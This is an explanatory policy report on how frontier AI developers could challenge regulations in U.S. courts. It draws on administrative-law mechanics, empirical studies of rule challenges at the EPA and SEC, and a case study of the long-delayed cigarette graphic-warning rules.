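# When AI companies can outspend their regulators in court: judging the risk and designing rules to withstand it

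## How a company challenges a rule in court, and what delay gives it

In the United States, a company that objects to a new law or regulation can ask a court to strike it down, usually before anyone has enforced it. Tobacco companies, telephone carriers, power producers and banks have all done so. Some of their suits stopped rules that the government had no power to make. Others failed but delayed a rule for years or left it narrower than the government first wrote it. Legislatures and agencies have now begun to write rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and these companies can afford long lawsuits. What they could gain by suing depends on how the case proceeds and who loses from the delay.

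### Who writes the law and who defends it

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A rule, or regulation, is a binding requirement that an agency writes under a power a statute gives it. In 2020, for example, Congress passed the No Surprises Act, a statute against surprise medical bills. Federal departments then wrote rules on how insurers and out-of-network doctors should settle payment disputes.

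A company can challenge a rule on more grounds than a statute. Congress does not have to give reasons for a law, so a company that attacks a statute mostly has to argue that it violates the Constitution or, for a state statute, that it conflicts with federal law. When a company challenges a federal agency's rule, judges also apply the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the general law on how federal agencies work. They check whether the agency stayed within the power Congress gave it, acted reasonably and explained why, and followed the required procedure. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff, covers these checks.

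Agencies often rely on other government lawyers to defend their rules. Justice Department lawyers defend most federal rules, and the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government at the Supreme Court, decides which losses to take there. A state's attorney general normally defends the state's statutes. All of these lawyers are elected officials or work for them, so an election can leave a rule without defenders while the case is still running.

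### One challenge, stage by stage

The Texas Medical Association, a doctors' group, sued over the surprise-billing rules on 30 November 2022, together with a hospital and a physician (Mejdrich, 2026, *Full 5th Circ. Invalidates Part Of No Surprises Act Rules*). The case is a fair guide to the stages of a court challenge because it went through most of them and the challengers won part of it.

A company can sue over a rule before it has been penalized for breaking it. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has allowed these pre-enforcement suits as soon as a rule forces people to change their conduct or risk serious penalties. The default deadline for suing is six years. Since 2024 that period has started when the rule first injures the particular plaintiff, so a company founded long after a rule came out can still challenge it. Many statutes set a much shorter deadline, often 60 or 90 days, and some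 send the case straight to a court of appeals.

The challenger's next move is often to ask for a court block, meaning any order that keeps the rule from applying while the case runs. The best-known kind is the preliminary injunction. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008) the justices set out the four things a challenger must show:

1. It is likely to win the case.
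2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of hardships tips in its favour.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

In that case environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training because it might injure whales and dolphins. Lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, but the justices held that harm must be likely. The groups lost, however, because the Court found that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the harm they feared. It never decided whether they were likely to win. So even when a challenger has a good legal argument, a government can argue against a pause by showing the judge what the public would lose during it. In practice, though, judges give great weight to whether the challenger is likely to win, and often reason that the public has no interest in enforcing an unlawful rule.

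Many judges find irreparable harm even when a company's only loss is money, because the APA does not allow damages. A company that spends millions on compliance and then wins cannot recover the money from the government. Section 705 of the APA provides a second way to delay a federal rule. WilmerHale's *United States Asks The Supreme Court To End "Universal" Preliminary Relief* (2024) quotes the statute, which lets a court "postpone the effective date of an agency action". The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, has read the section to allow a postponement for everyone, not only those who sued.

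How easily a challenger can get a rule blocked varies a great deal by court. *Why Does Industry Always Attack New Rules?*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, describes stays as rare in the D.C. Circuit, the Washington appeals court that hears many challenges to federal rules. By contrast, *Summer 2026 Update* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2026) counts 197 preliminary injunctions against the second Trump administration by the summer of 2025, which challengers won in the courts they expected to be friendliest. Many of those were not industry cases. The blocks were also fragile, as the administration had won 20 of the 25 disputes that had reached the Supreme Court's emergency docket by then.

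After deciding whether to block the rule during the case, the court decides whether the rule is lawful. The judge normally works from the record that the agency compiled, without a trial. If the rule is unlawful, the usual remedy is vacatur, a final ruling that cancels it. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) explains that vacatur removes the rule for everybody and normally requires only proof that the rule is unlawful, whereas an injunction binds people and requires the plaintiff to prove more. Sometimes a court instead sends a defective rule back to the agency and leaves it in force while the agency fixes it.

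Either side can appeal, and in the surprise-billing case both did. The full Fifth Circuit heard argument in September 2025 and struck down parts of the rules on 11 August 2026, three years and eight months after the filing. On 14 October the government petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether courts may ever vacate a rule for everyone, according to the Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026). The justices have already limited who an injunction can protect. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025) they held that it should protect the plaintiffs who sued and reach others only where the plaintiffs could not otherwise get complete relief. A similar limit on vacatur would matter much less for frontier AI, where the few companies concerned could all sue, than in an industry of thousands of firms.

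Once the judgment is final, the agency may have to start again, a step called remand. Remand takes time because a court may uphold a rule only on the reasons the agency gave when it issued the rule. To rely on better reasons its lawyers think of later, the agency has to write them into a new decision, usually publish a new proposal and answer comments on it, and then issue a new rule. Anyone the new rule injures may then challenge it.

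### The grounds of attack

Most challenges use one or more of five arguments.

- **No statutory authority:** Congress never gave the agency the power to make this rule.
- **Arbitrary and capricious:** the agency did not explain its rule rationally or did not answer the main objections to it.
- **Compelled speech:** a duty to publish or disclose something forces the company to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.
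- **Interstate commerce:** a state law burdens trade between the states, which the Constitution leaves to Congress.
- **Vagueness:** the law is so unclear that a company cannot tell what it forbids.

The first two apply to agency rules, and the other three can also bring down a statute (the commerce argument works only against states).

Companies now have a stronger argument that an agency has exceeded its authority. Until 2024, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. One study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that agencies won 77.4 percent of the time when appeals courts deferred and 53.6 percent when they did not, though other scholars who have compared such studies think the choice of standard hardly changes results. Under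 the "major questions" doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political significance. The Court used this doctrine in 2023 to stop the cancellation of about $430 billion in student loans, which the government had based on a power to "waive or modify" loan rules in an emergency. A company could raise the same objection if an agency stretched an old statute to cover AI models.

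The arbitrary-and-capricious argument can rest on a small omission. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer one concern that commenters had raised.

### How the two sides are unequal

A company's larger budget helps it more in some cases than in others. A challenge to a federal rule is decided on the record the agency has already compiled, so there is little to spend money on beyond good briefs. Suits over disputed facts can use up almost any budget. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) gives the example of the *New York Times* copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper sued in 2023, and by May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 docket entries and was not close to a resolution in the trial court.

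Expertise matters earlier, when the agency writes the rule. Engineers who understand the product have to find answers to the industry's technical objections before the comment period closes, because the court will look for those answers in the record. Judges are sometimes especially deferential to agency predictions that rest on science, though.

The company also knows what its product does and what compliance would cost, while the agency often has to ask. According to a Legal Planet post, companies tell courts that a rule would be catastrophic while telling investors that it would be no trouble. The post names no cases, so this is a practitioner's impression. It also cites studies done after rules took effect, which found that the government's own cost estimates were on average too high or about right.

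Delay also affects the two sides differently. If a court has blocked the rule, the company carries on as before and gains from each month of delay, while the public goes without whatever protection the rule offered. If the rule applies during the case, the company pays to comply and has a strong reason to want a quick ruling. So whether a court blocks the rule often matters more than how long the lawsuit lasts. Delay matters even more in AI because the technology changes so quickly. The Texas doctors filed on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an AI rule written that day and delayed for as long as their case lasted would have taken effect after the release of models its drafters had never seen.

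Wilf-Townsend adds that delay can also change the result, because judges find it harder to rule against an industry that has grown around an unsettled legal question. But he thinks nobody can tell in advance who will gain from delay. In health care, for example, uncertainty about liability may keep companies from using AI at all. In most of his cases, AI companies are the defendants. When a company challenges a rule, it is easier to predict who will gain, since that depends largely on whether the court blocks the rule during the case.

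In his 1974 article "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead", the legal scholar Marc Galanter offered a more general account of why some parties do better in court. He divided parties into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", who go often. A repeat player can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones likely to produce a helpful precedent. Over many years, this moves the law in its favor. In *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer call Galanter's article perhaps the most influential ever published in its field.

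Galanter's argument does not simply favour companies over regulators, because the government is the biggest repeat player. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (2024) notes that governments have generally done better in litigation than businesses, and businesses better than individuals. But a regulator defending a rule loses much of the advantage Galanter described, because the challenger picks which rule to attack, when, and often in which court. The regulator can choose only whether to settle, and whether to appeal if it loses.

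### Separating court delay from other delay

A rule's delay can be measured as the time between the day the legislature passed the law and the day companies had to obey it, minus any waiting period the legislature chose. That delay has three parts, according to whose decision would have ended the wait. This is a fairer count than blaming lawsuits for the whole time, as people often do.

Time under a court block means the months when a rule would have applied if a court order had not stopped it. A pending lawsuit alone does not count, because no time is lost if companies obey the rule while they sue. If a court cancels a rule and a higher court later reverses that ruling, the months between the two rulings also count.

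Time under the agency's control covers writing the rule, missing deadlines and rewriting the rule after a remand. Including the rewriting is debatable, since the lawsuit caused it, but one agency may take nine months to respond to a remand and another seven years, and the court is not responsible for the difference. A court can order an agency to act if it delays unreasonably, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)*, it cannot tell the agency how to act.

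Time lost to politics is the delay after a new administration withdraws or stops defending a rule, or after lawmakers refuse to fund it. In November 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld efficiency rules for gas furnaces and commercial water heaters that the Biden administration had issued. *Supreme Court revives gas industry fight over Biden efficiency regs* (Farah, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court threw out that ruling and told the lower court to reconsider "in light of the position" of the Trump administration. The Solicitor General had told the justices that the Energy Department no longer stood by the legal basis of the rules. Any delay that follows will appear on a court docket, even though an election caused it. This kind of delay may grow, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court also overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies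 from dismissal by the president.

Suppose a law takes effect after six years. The legislature allowed one year, the agency took two years longer than that to write the rule, a court blocked it for eighteen months, and a new administration shelved it for another eighteen. The lawsuit accounts for a year and a half of the five-year delay. This count misses rules that arrive on time but are weaker because of a partial loss in court, a settlement or the agency's own caution, so weakening needs a separate record.

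### The case for court review

Agencies sometimes break the law, and the people they regulate need a way to stop them. Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argues for vacatur in Raw Story's *Trump's new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force for years* (2026), saying that when a court finds a rule unlawful, "sometimes the only sensible solution is to wipe it off the books". Unions, charities and immigrants benefit as well as companies, and they brought many of the suits behind the injunctions of 2025. People who think a rule is too weak can also sue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that without vacatur they would effectively have no remedy, because the agency does not regulate them and an order protecting only them would achieve nothing.

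If a court blocks a rule and later finds that the agency had no power to issue it, the months of the block should not count as delay, because the block kept an unlawful rule from applying. Slow courts also hurt challengers like this, as the Texas doctors found. A win is harder to classify when the court rejects the rule because the agency explained it poorly. The agency may then be free to issue the same rule again with better reasons, so the company has gained time from a mistake that more careful drafting would have avoided.

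## How often regulated industries sue, how often they win, and which ones do

For years, the usual starting rate for forecasting whether a new rule would be challenged in court was 80 percent, supposedly the share of the Environmental Protection Agency's rules that opponents challenged. The figure began as a ballpark guess, according to staff who had served under William Ruckelshaus and whom Coglianese (1997) interviewed for *Assessing Consensus*. Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency twice, used it in speeches, and scholars, officials and journalists repeated it for decades.

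In Coglianese's own count, which leaves out corrections and technical amendments, the EPA issued 1,568 rules from 1987 to 1991 and faced 411 cases in the federal appeals courts, a challenge rate of 26 percent. The rate falls to 19 percent with the White House budget office's longer list of EPA rules. Opponents challenged important rules at a higher rate. Among 220 nationwide rules on air pollution and hazardous waste that the EPA listed as significant between 1980 and 1991, they challenged 77, or 35 percent.

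These figures count filings by anyone, including environmental groups that wanted stricter rules. They are also a poor guide to how many cases judges decided, because many settle. After the EPA issued a rule on cleaner gasoline in 1994, the American Petroleum Institute and Texaco petitioned within ten days, objecting that the agency would publish data about individual refiners. The EPA settled and agreed to release less. It had written the rule in formal negotiations with the oil industry and other groups, and newspapers had praised it as a model of how to avoid lawsuits. Of the first twelve rules the agency finished through such negotiations, at least six drew petitions, some of them from groups that had taken part.

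### Major rules

*Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, is a better guide for an expensive rule. It covers all 1,870 federal rules that counted as "major" under the Congressional Review Act from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration, including the many that nobody challenged in court. A major rule is, roughly, one that will affect the economy by at least $100 million a year.

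Opponents challenged 397 of the major rules, about 21 percent. The rate was 18 percent at the Department of Health and Human Services, which issues far more major rules than any other department, and 76 percent at the EPA. The old guess of 80 percent was nearly right for the EPA's most expensive rules but badly wrong for its rules as a whole. Cost alone cannot explain the difference between the two agencies, since all of these rules were major. Part of the reason is probably that many of the health department's major rules set yearly Medicare payment rates.

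Courts had written at least one opinion on 320 of the challenged rules, and 49 percent of those survived intact. That rate probably understates a typical major rule's chance of surviving a lawsuit, because challengers choose which rules to attack and presumably prefer weak ones. About 9 percent of all 1,870 rules lost at least partly in court. A loss does not always eliminate the rule. EPA rules survived intact only 36 percent of the time, but the figure is 62 percent if it includes mixed results, such as remands that left the rule in force.

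Agencies have done worse in court over time. Challengers sued over about 17 percent of the Clinton administration's major rules and 28 percent of the first Trump administration's, and the share of challenged rules that survived intact fell from 63 to 31 percent. Early figures for the Biden administration show a partial recovery. All these figures include suits by states, unions and campaign groups, so they do not measure the power of industry. Judges appointed by Republican presidents upheld major rules as often as judges appointed by Democrats.

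Where challengers file has changed even more. Over half of the challenges to Clinton's major rules began in the D.C. Circuit, compared with 12 percent of the challenges to Trump's. Under Biden, almost 40 percent began in the Fifth Circuit or one of the district courts below it. Challengers also filed in several courts at once against 33 percent of Trump's challenged rules, up from 10 percent of George W. Bush's. This may account for some of the fall in agencies' success, even if judges are no stricter. Dimenstein and colleagues count a rule as a mixed result when two courts disagree about it, so an agency sued in several courts has to win in all of them to get a clear win.

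### The SEC

Litigants challenge a much smaller share of rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, than from the EPA. *Judicial Review of SEC Rulemaking* (Pritchard 2026) summarizes a study, by Pritchard and three co-authors, of the 336 rules that the SEC adopted after public comment between 1995 and 2024. Litigants challenged 27 of these rules (8 percent). The SEC won every challenge to 12 of the 27 and lost at least one challenge to each of the other 15.

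The risk was higher under Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025. Litigants challenged seven of the 45 Gensler-era rules in the sample, and courts struck down six. Under earlier chairs, litigants challenged 20 of 291 rules, and nine of those lost in court. With only seven challenges under Gensler, one different decision would have cut the loss rate from 86 to 71 percent. The challenge rate, which rose from about 7 to 16 percent, is a safer basis for forecasts. Even under Gensler, 38 of the 45 rules drew no suit.

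A change of chair explains only part of the rise in suits against the SEC. *Suing the SEC* (Rose, 2026) traces the rise to the 2010s, under both parties, and notes that the number has dropped again under Paul Atkins, who favours deregulation. Rose thinks a more sympathetic Supreme Court and Gensler's ambitious agenda each contributed, and that suing the SEC had also become more worthwhile for companies.

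Rule drafters can use public comments to anticipate lawsuits. Pritchard et al. used language models to sort 62,751 comments and the records of 4,298 meetings with officials. Comments that threatened litigation or pointed out legal weaknesses were strongly associated with later suits, and threats from industry groups were credible. The number of comments did not help predict a suit after adjustment for other features of the record. Meetings with SEC officials did, although meetings with industry groups in particular were associated with fewer suits, perhaps because the two sides settled some objections there.

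The comments were a poorer guide to who would win, except that rules industry disliked did worse in court. The legal argument mattered more. Constitutional claims were relatively unsuccessful, while simpler complaints, such as that the SEC had ignored comments or had not connected its rule to a real problem, were more closely associated with agency losses.

### What the threat of a suit can win

Wagner (2012), in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, examined all 90 rules the EPA had issued to limit toxic air pollution from particular industries. Only seven, just under 8 percent, went to judgment in court. Environmental groups brought six of those seven cases and usually succeeded. The published decisions alone would suggest that industry hardly fought these rules.

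But at least a third of the 90 rules drew a notice of appeal or a petition asking the EPA to reconsider, and industry filed more of the petitions than anyone else. Some of these disputes ended in settlements. When the cement industry threatened to sue over a 1999 rule on cement kilns, for example, the EPA agreed to a settlement with 24 changes.

Wagner argues that the power to sue gives industry leverage long before anyone files a case. Each case that went to judgment added about two years to the process, so staff who want to finish a rule have reason to satisfy whoever seems most likely to sue. For these rules, that was nearly always industry. Companies and their associations had more than 80 informal contacts with the EPA per rule, on average, before the agency published a proposal, while public interest groups had fewer than one. During the comment period, industry sent about seventeen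 comments for each one from a public interest group. On average, 82 percent of the EPA's changes between the proposed and final rule weakened it, and the agency made about one weakening change for every two industry commenters. Wagner found no similar link between public interest comments and changes that made a rule stricter.

This pattern fits the leverage argument, but it does not show how much of the weakening came from fear of a lawsuit. Companies know their own factories, so some of their objections were surely correct, and an agency with no fear of courts would still have fixed its mistakes. Wagner also counted the changes without measuring how much each one mattered. The threat of litigation probably caused some of the weakening, since lawyers who practise before the agency say so, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the industry's better information.

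People who sue to strengthen a rule risk ending up with no rule. In most cases where a court cancelled a rule at environmental groups' request, the EPA had not issued a replacement, and some industries had no federal standard for years.

### Does litigation slow rulemaking?

Many scholars of administrative law make the broader claim that agencies fear the courts so much that they write rules slowly or hardly at all, which they call ossification. Coglianese and Walters (2020) tested this in *Litigating EPA Rules* by comparing all the rules the EPA had issued since its creation in 1970 with all the appellate decisions involving it, and by reviewing earlier studies. The EPA had issued tens of thousands of rules, and courts had reviewed and struck down a modest share, with little change over time. Coglianese and Walters saw little evidence of ossification, and noted that the case for it rested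 on case studies, anecdotes and claims like Ruckelshaus's 80 percent. They suggest that the EPA's staff learned early how to write rules that hold up in court.

That is good evidence that lawsuits did not bring the EPA to a standstill. It is weaker evidence about any single important rule, because most of the tens of thousands of rules were minor and the total does not show how long the few expensive ones took. Wagner's data cannot settle whether lawsuits slow rules down either, since Congress had set deadlines for the air-toxics rules and courts were enforcing most of those deadlines.

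Both accounts may be right. If the EPA's staff protect a rule by leaving out whatever the industry would attack, the agency will issue its rules on time and rarely lose in court, but the rules will be weaker. Coglianese and Walters measured the number of rules and the results in court, while Wagner looked at what was in the rules. An agency writing its first rules on a subject would lack the experience that Coglianese and Walters credit for the EPA's record.

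### Which industries sue

*Administrative Law as a Choice of Business Strategy* (Parrillo 2025) compares industries directly, whereas the figures so far mix industry suits with everyone else's or cover a single agency. Nicholas Parrillo, a Yale law professor, searched federal court dockets for suits that companies and trade associations brought against their main health and safety regulator between January 2013 and January 2021. He studied twelve industry-agency pairs, extended several of the searches back to the 1980s or 1990s and forward to 2024, and interviewed lawyers who work in these fields. The table gives his 2013 to 2021 counts, which include only suits against safety restrictions.

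| Industry and regulator | Whom the rules mainly protect | Suits by trade associations | Suits by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat and poultry processors, Food Safety and Inspection Service | Customers | None | None |
| Drugmakers, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Customers | None | 17 companies sued, 13 of them outside the largest 200 |
| Carmakers, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Customers | None | None |
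| Airlines, Federal Aviation Administration | Customers | None | None |
| Makers of children's products, Consumer Product Safety Commission | Customers | None | None |
| Nuclear plant operators, Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The public | 1, on a minor issue | None |
| Coal mines, Mine Safety and Health Administration | Workers | 2 | 8 of the 15 largest companies sued |
| Employers in general, Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Workers | More than 25 | About 100 suits |
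| Power companies, EPA | Third parties | 22 | 9 of the 20 largest utilities sued |
| Trucking companies, Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | Drivers and other road users | 4 | 17 suits |
| Hospitals, Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services | Patients | None in a sample | None in a sample |
| Nursing homes, Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services | Residents | 1 | At least 3 of the 10 largest chains sued, plus at least 20 other suits |

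Parrillo finds that companies rarely sue when two conditions hold together. First, they have a close and continuing relationship with the regulator, and each company wants its goodwill because they know it will keep making decisions that affect their business. Second, the company's commercial interest agrees with the purpose of the rule, as it usually does when the rule protects the company's own customers. Suits are common over rules that protect workers or outsiders, because the company does not bear most of the cost of harming them.

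Some companies have a close relationship with their regulator. In the meat industry, government inspectors check every animal before and after slaughter and visit every processing plant daily. The FDA's control over new drug approvals gives it so much power over drugmakers that they often follow its suggestions even when no rule requires them to. No company has gone to court over a refusal to approve a new drug since 1979.

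A close relationship with a regulator does not by itself prevent suits. Coal companies deal with their safety regulator constantly and still sue it. The best evidence that a rule's purpose matters comes from industries that sue over one kind of rule and accept another. Carmakers have sued their safety regulator over fuel economy rules, which protect the environment, but hardly ever over car safety rules. Hospitals often sue over what Medicare pays them but do not seem to sue over patient safety. In these cases the companies and the agency are the same, so the relationship cannot explain the difference. Parrillo is less sure whether a shared interest would prevent suits without a close relationship. The nearest example is makers of children's products, who rarely sue.

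He describes five ways in which a duty to protect customers can keep an industry out of court:

1. A company that fights a safety regulator may make customers suspect that its product is dangerous.
2. Customers trust a product partly because they trust the regulator, so the whole industry gains from protecting the regulator's reputation.
3. The regulator can exploit these worries by threatening bad publicity.
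4. The industry turns to quieter methods, such as lobbying the members of Congress who oversee the agency.
5. The agency assumes that companies do not want to hurt their customers and leaves them alone, so they have nothing to sue about.

An industry may rarely sue its regulator because it fears bad publicity and needs public trust, or because lobbying and a trusting agency give it power over the regulator. A lack of lawsuits therefore doesn't show which side is in charge. Parrillo doesn't think industry control is ever the full explanation, because each of the rarely sued agencies has at times made costly demands without being sued. For example, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can warn retailers about a product before any hearing. Amazon and other large retailers dropped an infant lounger that one company had refused to recall. Boppy, a larger company, had agreed to recall 3.3 million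 of its own loungers.

Nuclear power is hard to explain with the customer-protection theory. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission protects the public from radiation, and most of the people at risk are not a plant's customers in any meaningful way, so the theory implies that plant operators should sue as power companies sue the EPA. Yet Parrillo found no suit by an operator against the Commission's safety regulation in the 35 years to January 2024. Operators often sided with the Commission in court. Their trade association brought one suit, over the disposal of the least dangerous radioactive waste, and lost.

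Part of the reason may be the Commission's power. It keeps full-time inspectors at every plant, can change a licence while it is in force, and can shut a plant down. But Parrillo gives most weight to the public's fear of nuclear accidents, which means the industry needs a regulator people trust. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, more than 140,000 people left the area and new orders for plants stopped, although the accident had no detectable effects on health.

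The explanation is plausible, but it stretches the theory. If public fear, and not only customer protection, can align a company's interests with a regulator's, it becomes easier to find an alignment after the fact wherever suits are rare. Nursing homes pose the opposite problem, since they sue even though their residents are their customers. Parrillo answers that families choose a home mainly by location, find it hard to judge the quality of care, and cannot easily move a resident. This is sensible too, but he offered it already knowing who had sued. He calls his account a provisional map that others should test. Anyone applying it to a new industry, such as AI, should judge how well the industry's interests match the rule's purpose before checking whether its companies sue.

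Parrillo doubts that companies avoid suing technical agencies because judges defer to them, since the EPA is as technical as any agency and companies sue it constantly. Another rival explanation is that companies expect judges to be afraid of cancelling a rule when a death could easily be traced to the decision. He thinks this may explain a little, but mining companies have sued over rules on evacuation routes and breathable air in emergencies.

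An industry's willingness to fight regulation can change. Carmakers believed until about 1990 that safety did not sell, and until then they resisted regulation. Drugmakers fought the FDA in the 1960s and 1970s, then discovered that the agency's approval was worth having.

### Rules that never reach a court

All of these studies begin with federal agencies, so they give no base rate for suits against state laws. The studies that calculate challenge rates also count only rules that an agency finished. They miss any rule an agency abandoned because it expected to be sued, so an industry whose threats always worked would have a challenge rate of zero.

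The nearest evidence comes from proposals that the SEC never adopted. In *SEC Rulemaking*, Pritchard, Guseva and colleagues (2025) found that proposals with more recorded SEC meetings were less likely to become rules, and those that did were more likely to end up in court. They read these meetings as a sign of strong opposition from people who could credibly threaten to sue. But a bad proposal would also attract many meetings, so the finding cannot show how many sound rules the SEC gave up.

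Wagner's count of weakened rules has a similar gap. It compares the proposed rule with the final one, so it leaves out anything the EPA conceded during the 80 or so contacts with industry that came before the proposal.

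## Tobacco: cigarette warnings ordered in 2009 and still not in force

Cigarette packs sold in the United States still carry the text warnings that Congress wrote in 1984, usually on the side of the pack and covering about 5 percent of its surface. In June 2009 Congress ordered nine new warnings with colour pictures, which were to fill the top half of the front and back. No company has had to print them. Tobacco companies have filed at least five suits over the warnings since then, and courts have blocked both rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to require them. But lawsuits don't account for the whole delay, because the FDA had no rule for a court to block for more than half of the seventeen years since 2009.

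### How the FDA got its power over tobacco

In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes for the first time, reasoning that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. It issued rules against selling and advertising tobacco to minors. The companies sued, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled against the agency 5–4. The majority argued that ordinary drug law would have required the FDA to ban cigarettes because it had found them dangerous, yet Congress had passed several tobacco statutes that assumed they would stay on sale. The FDA had also told Congress for decades that it had no authority over cigarettes.

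Congress responded nine years later with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which gave the FDA express authority over tobacco and required it to reissue the 1996 rules. Those rules took effect in 2010. Congress left the agency much less to decide about warnings. It wrote the nine sentences itself (one is "Smoking can kill you") and fixed their size. It gave the FDA 24 months to add the pictures and companies another 15 months to change their packs, so the warnings were due by 22 September 2012.

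| Date | What happened | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2009 | The Act becomes law | |
| 22 June 2011 | The FDA issues its first rule, with nine warnings | |
| August 2012 | The D.C. Circuit cancels the 2011 rule | Compelled speech |
| October 2016 | Health groups sue the FDA for failing to replace it | Unreasonable delay |
| September 2018 | A Massachusetts judge rules for the health groups | Unreasonable delay |
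| 18 March 2020 | The FDA publishes its second rule, with eleven warnings, to apply from 18 June 2021 | |
| 3 April 2020 | R.J. Reynolds and others sue in the Eastern District of Texas | Speech, statutory authority and procedure |
| May 2020 to November 2022 | The Texas judge postpones the rule ten times | Relief while the case runs |
| 7 December 2022 | The Texas judge cancels the rule | Compelled speech |
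| 21 March 2024 | The Fifth Circuit reverses that ruling | Compelled speech |
| January 2025 | The Texas judge postpones the rule until final judgment | No statutory authority |
| 29 August 2025 | A Georgia judge cancels the rule in a suit by Philip Morris | Undisclosed data |
| 18 August 2026 | The Fifth Circuit upholds the January 2025 postponement | No statutory authority |

### Why the 2011 rule failed

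The 2011 rule used Congress's nine sentences word for word. The FDA added pictures, including ones of a dead body and a crying woman, and the telephone number 1-800-QUIT-NOW. Five companies led by R.J. Reynolds sued, claiming that the rule compelled their speech.

Judges apply one of two tests to such a claim, and the choice of test often decides the case. The lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), lets the government make a business publish purely factual and uncontroversial information, as long as the duty is justified and not unduly burdensome. The stricter test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), requires the government to show that its measure directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The D.C. Circuit chose the stricter test because it thought the FDA meant the pictures to provoke emotion and was not correcting any particular deception. It then found no "shred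 of evidence" that the pictures would reduce smoking, the FDA's stated aim for the rule.

The companies had also challenged the Act itself, and they lost that case at the Sixth Circuit in the same year. The Sixth Circuit described pictures that would count as factual, such as a smoker's lungs beside a nonsmoker's (Smith, 2024, *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*). So by the end of 2012 the FDA knew which pictures one court had rejected and what kinds another would probably accept.

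### Seven years without a proposal

The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review its loss. In March 2013 the FDA announced that it would write a new rule, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *American Academy of Pediatrics, et al. v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration* (2018). In 2014 the full D.C. Circuit strengthened the government's legal position by overruling the part of the 2012 decision that had limited the lenient test to corrections of deceptive claims. The FDA still had not proposed a new rule by October 2016, when eight health and medical groups and several paediatricians sued it.

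In September 2018 the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2018) found that the FDA had both "unlawfully withheld" and "unreasonably delayed" the rule. Law360's *American Academy of Pediatrics v. United States Food and Drug Administration* reports that the agency replied that it needed more research and could not finish before the summer of 2021. The judge set a deadline of 15 March 2020, and the FDA published the rule three days late. So this lawsuit shortened the delay by more than a year.

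The FDA had some excuse for the delay, because the D.C. Circuit had faulted it for lack of evidence and it responded with sixteen focus groups and two quantitative studies. It had probably done much of that work before the judge set her deadline, so the last eighteen months understate how long the whole job needed. Even so, it is hard to see why the research and drafting took seven years when the FDA wrote the 2011 rule in two.

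### How the FDA's repairs caused new problems

The FDA designed the 2020 rule to avoid losing in court again, as it had in 2012. It argued that the warnings would improve public understanding of the risks, rather than reduce smoking, which would have been hard to prove. To show this, it tested whether people found each warning new and felt they had learned something from it. Familiar statements do badly on such a test, so the FDA kept only two of the nine that Congress had written. It dropped "Cigarettes are addictive", among others, and wrote new warnings about less well-known harms such as cataracts, diabetes and amputation. It proposed thirteen warnings and settled on eleven.

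This eventually defeated the speech claim, although the Texas trial judge, J. Campbell Barker, accepted the claim and cancelled the rule in December 2022. He thought photorealistic pictures were too open to interpretation to be purely factual. A viewer might, for example, take the heart-disease warning to mean that open-heart surgery is the usual treatment. Smith, writing for the Fifth Circuit, answered that a reasonable viewer reads a picture together with the words beside it. The court applied the lenient test and upheld the warnings. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in November 2024.

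The companies next challenged the FDA's rewriting of the warnings. The Act makes it illegal to sell cigarettes without "one of the following labels" and lists nine. The FDA relied on a clause that lets it "adjust" the text of the label requirements when a change would improve public understanding. It also cited a section that bars cigarette warnings beyond those in the Act "except to the extent" that the agency requires "additional or different statements". Willett (2026), in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*, rejected both readings for the Fifth Circuit. He held that the nine labels were a closed list, that the power to adjust the text does not include adding to it, and that the other section protects only warnings the FDA has the power to require under other parts of the law.

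The FDA's error on the number of warnings was less obvious than the panel's unanimity suggests. In *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2025), Judge Lisa Godbey Wood of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia read the words "additional or different statements" as clear permission for eleven warnings. The FDA also wrote the rule in 2020, four years before *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies on such questions. The Fifth Circuit decided only that the companies were likely to win on this point, and Barker has yet to give a final judgment.

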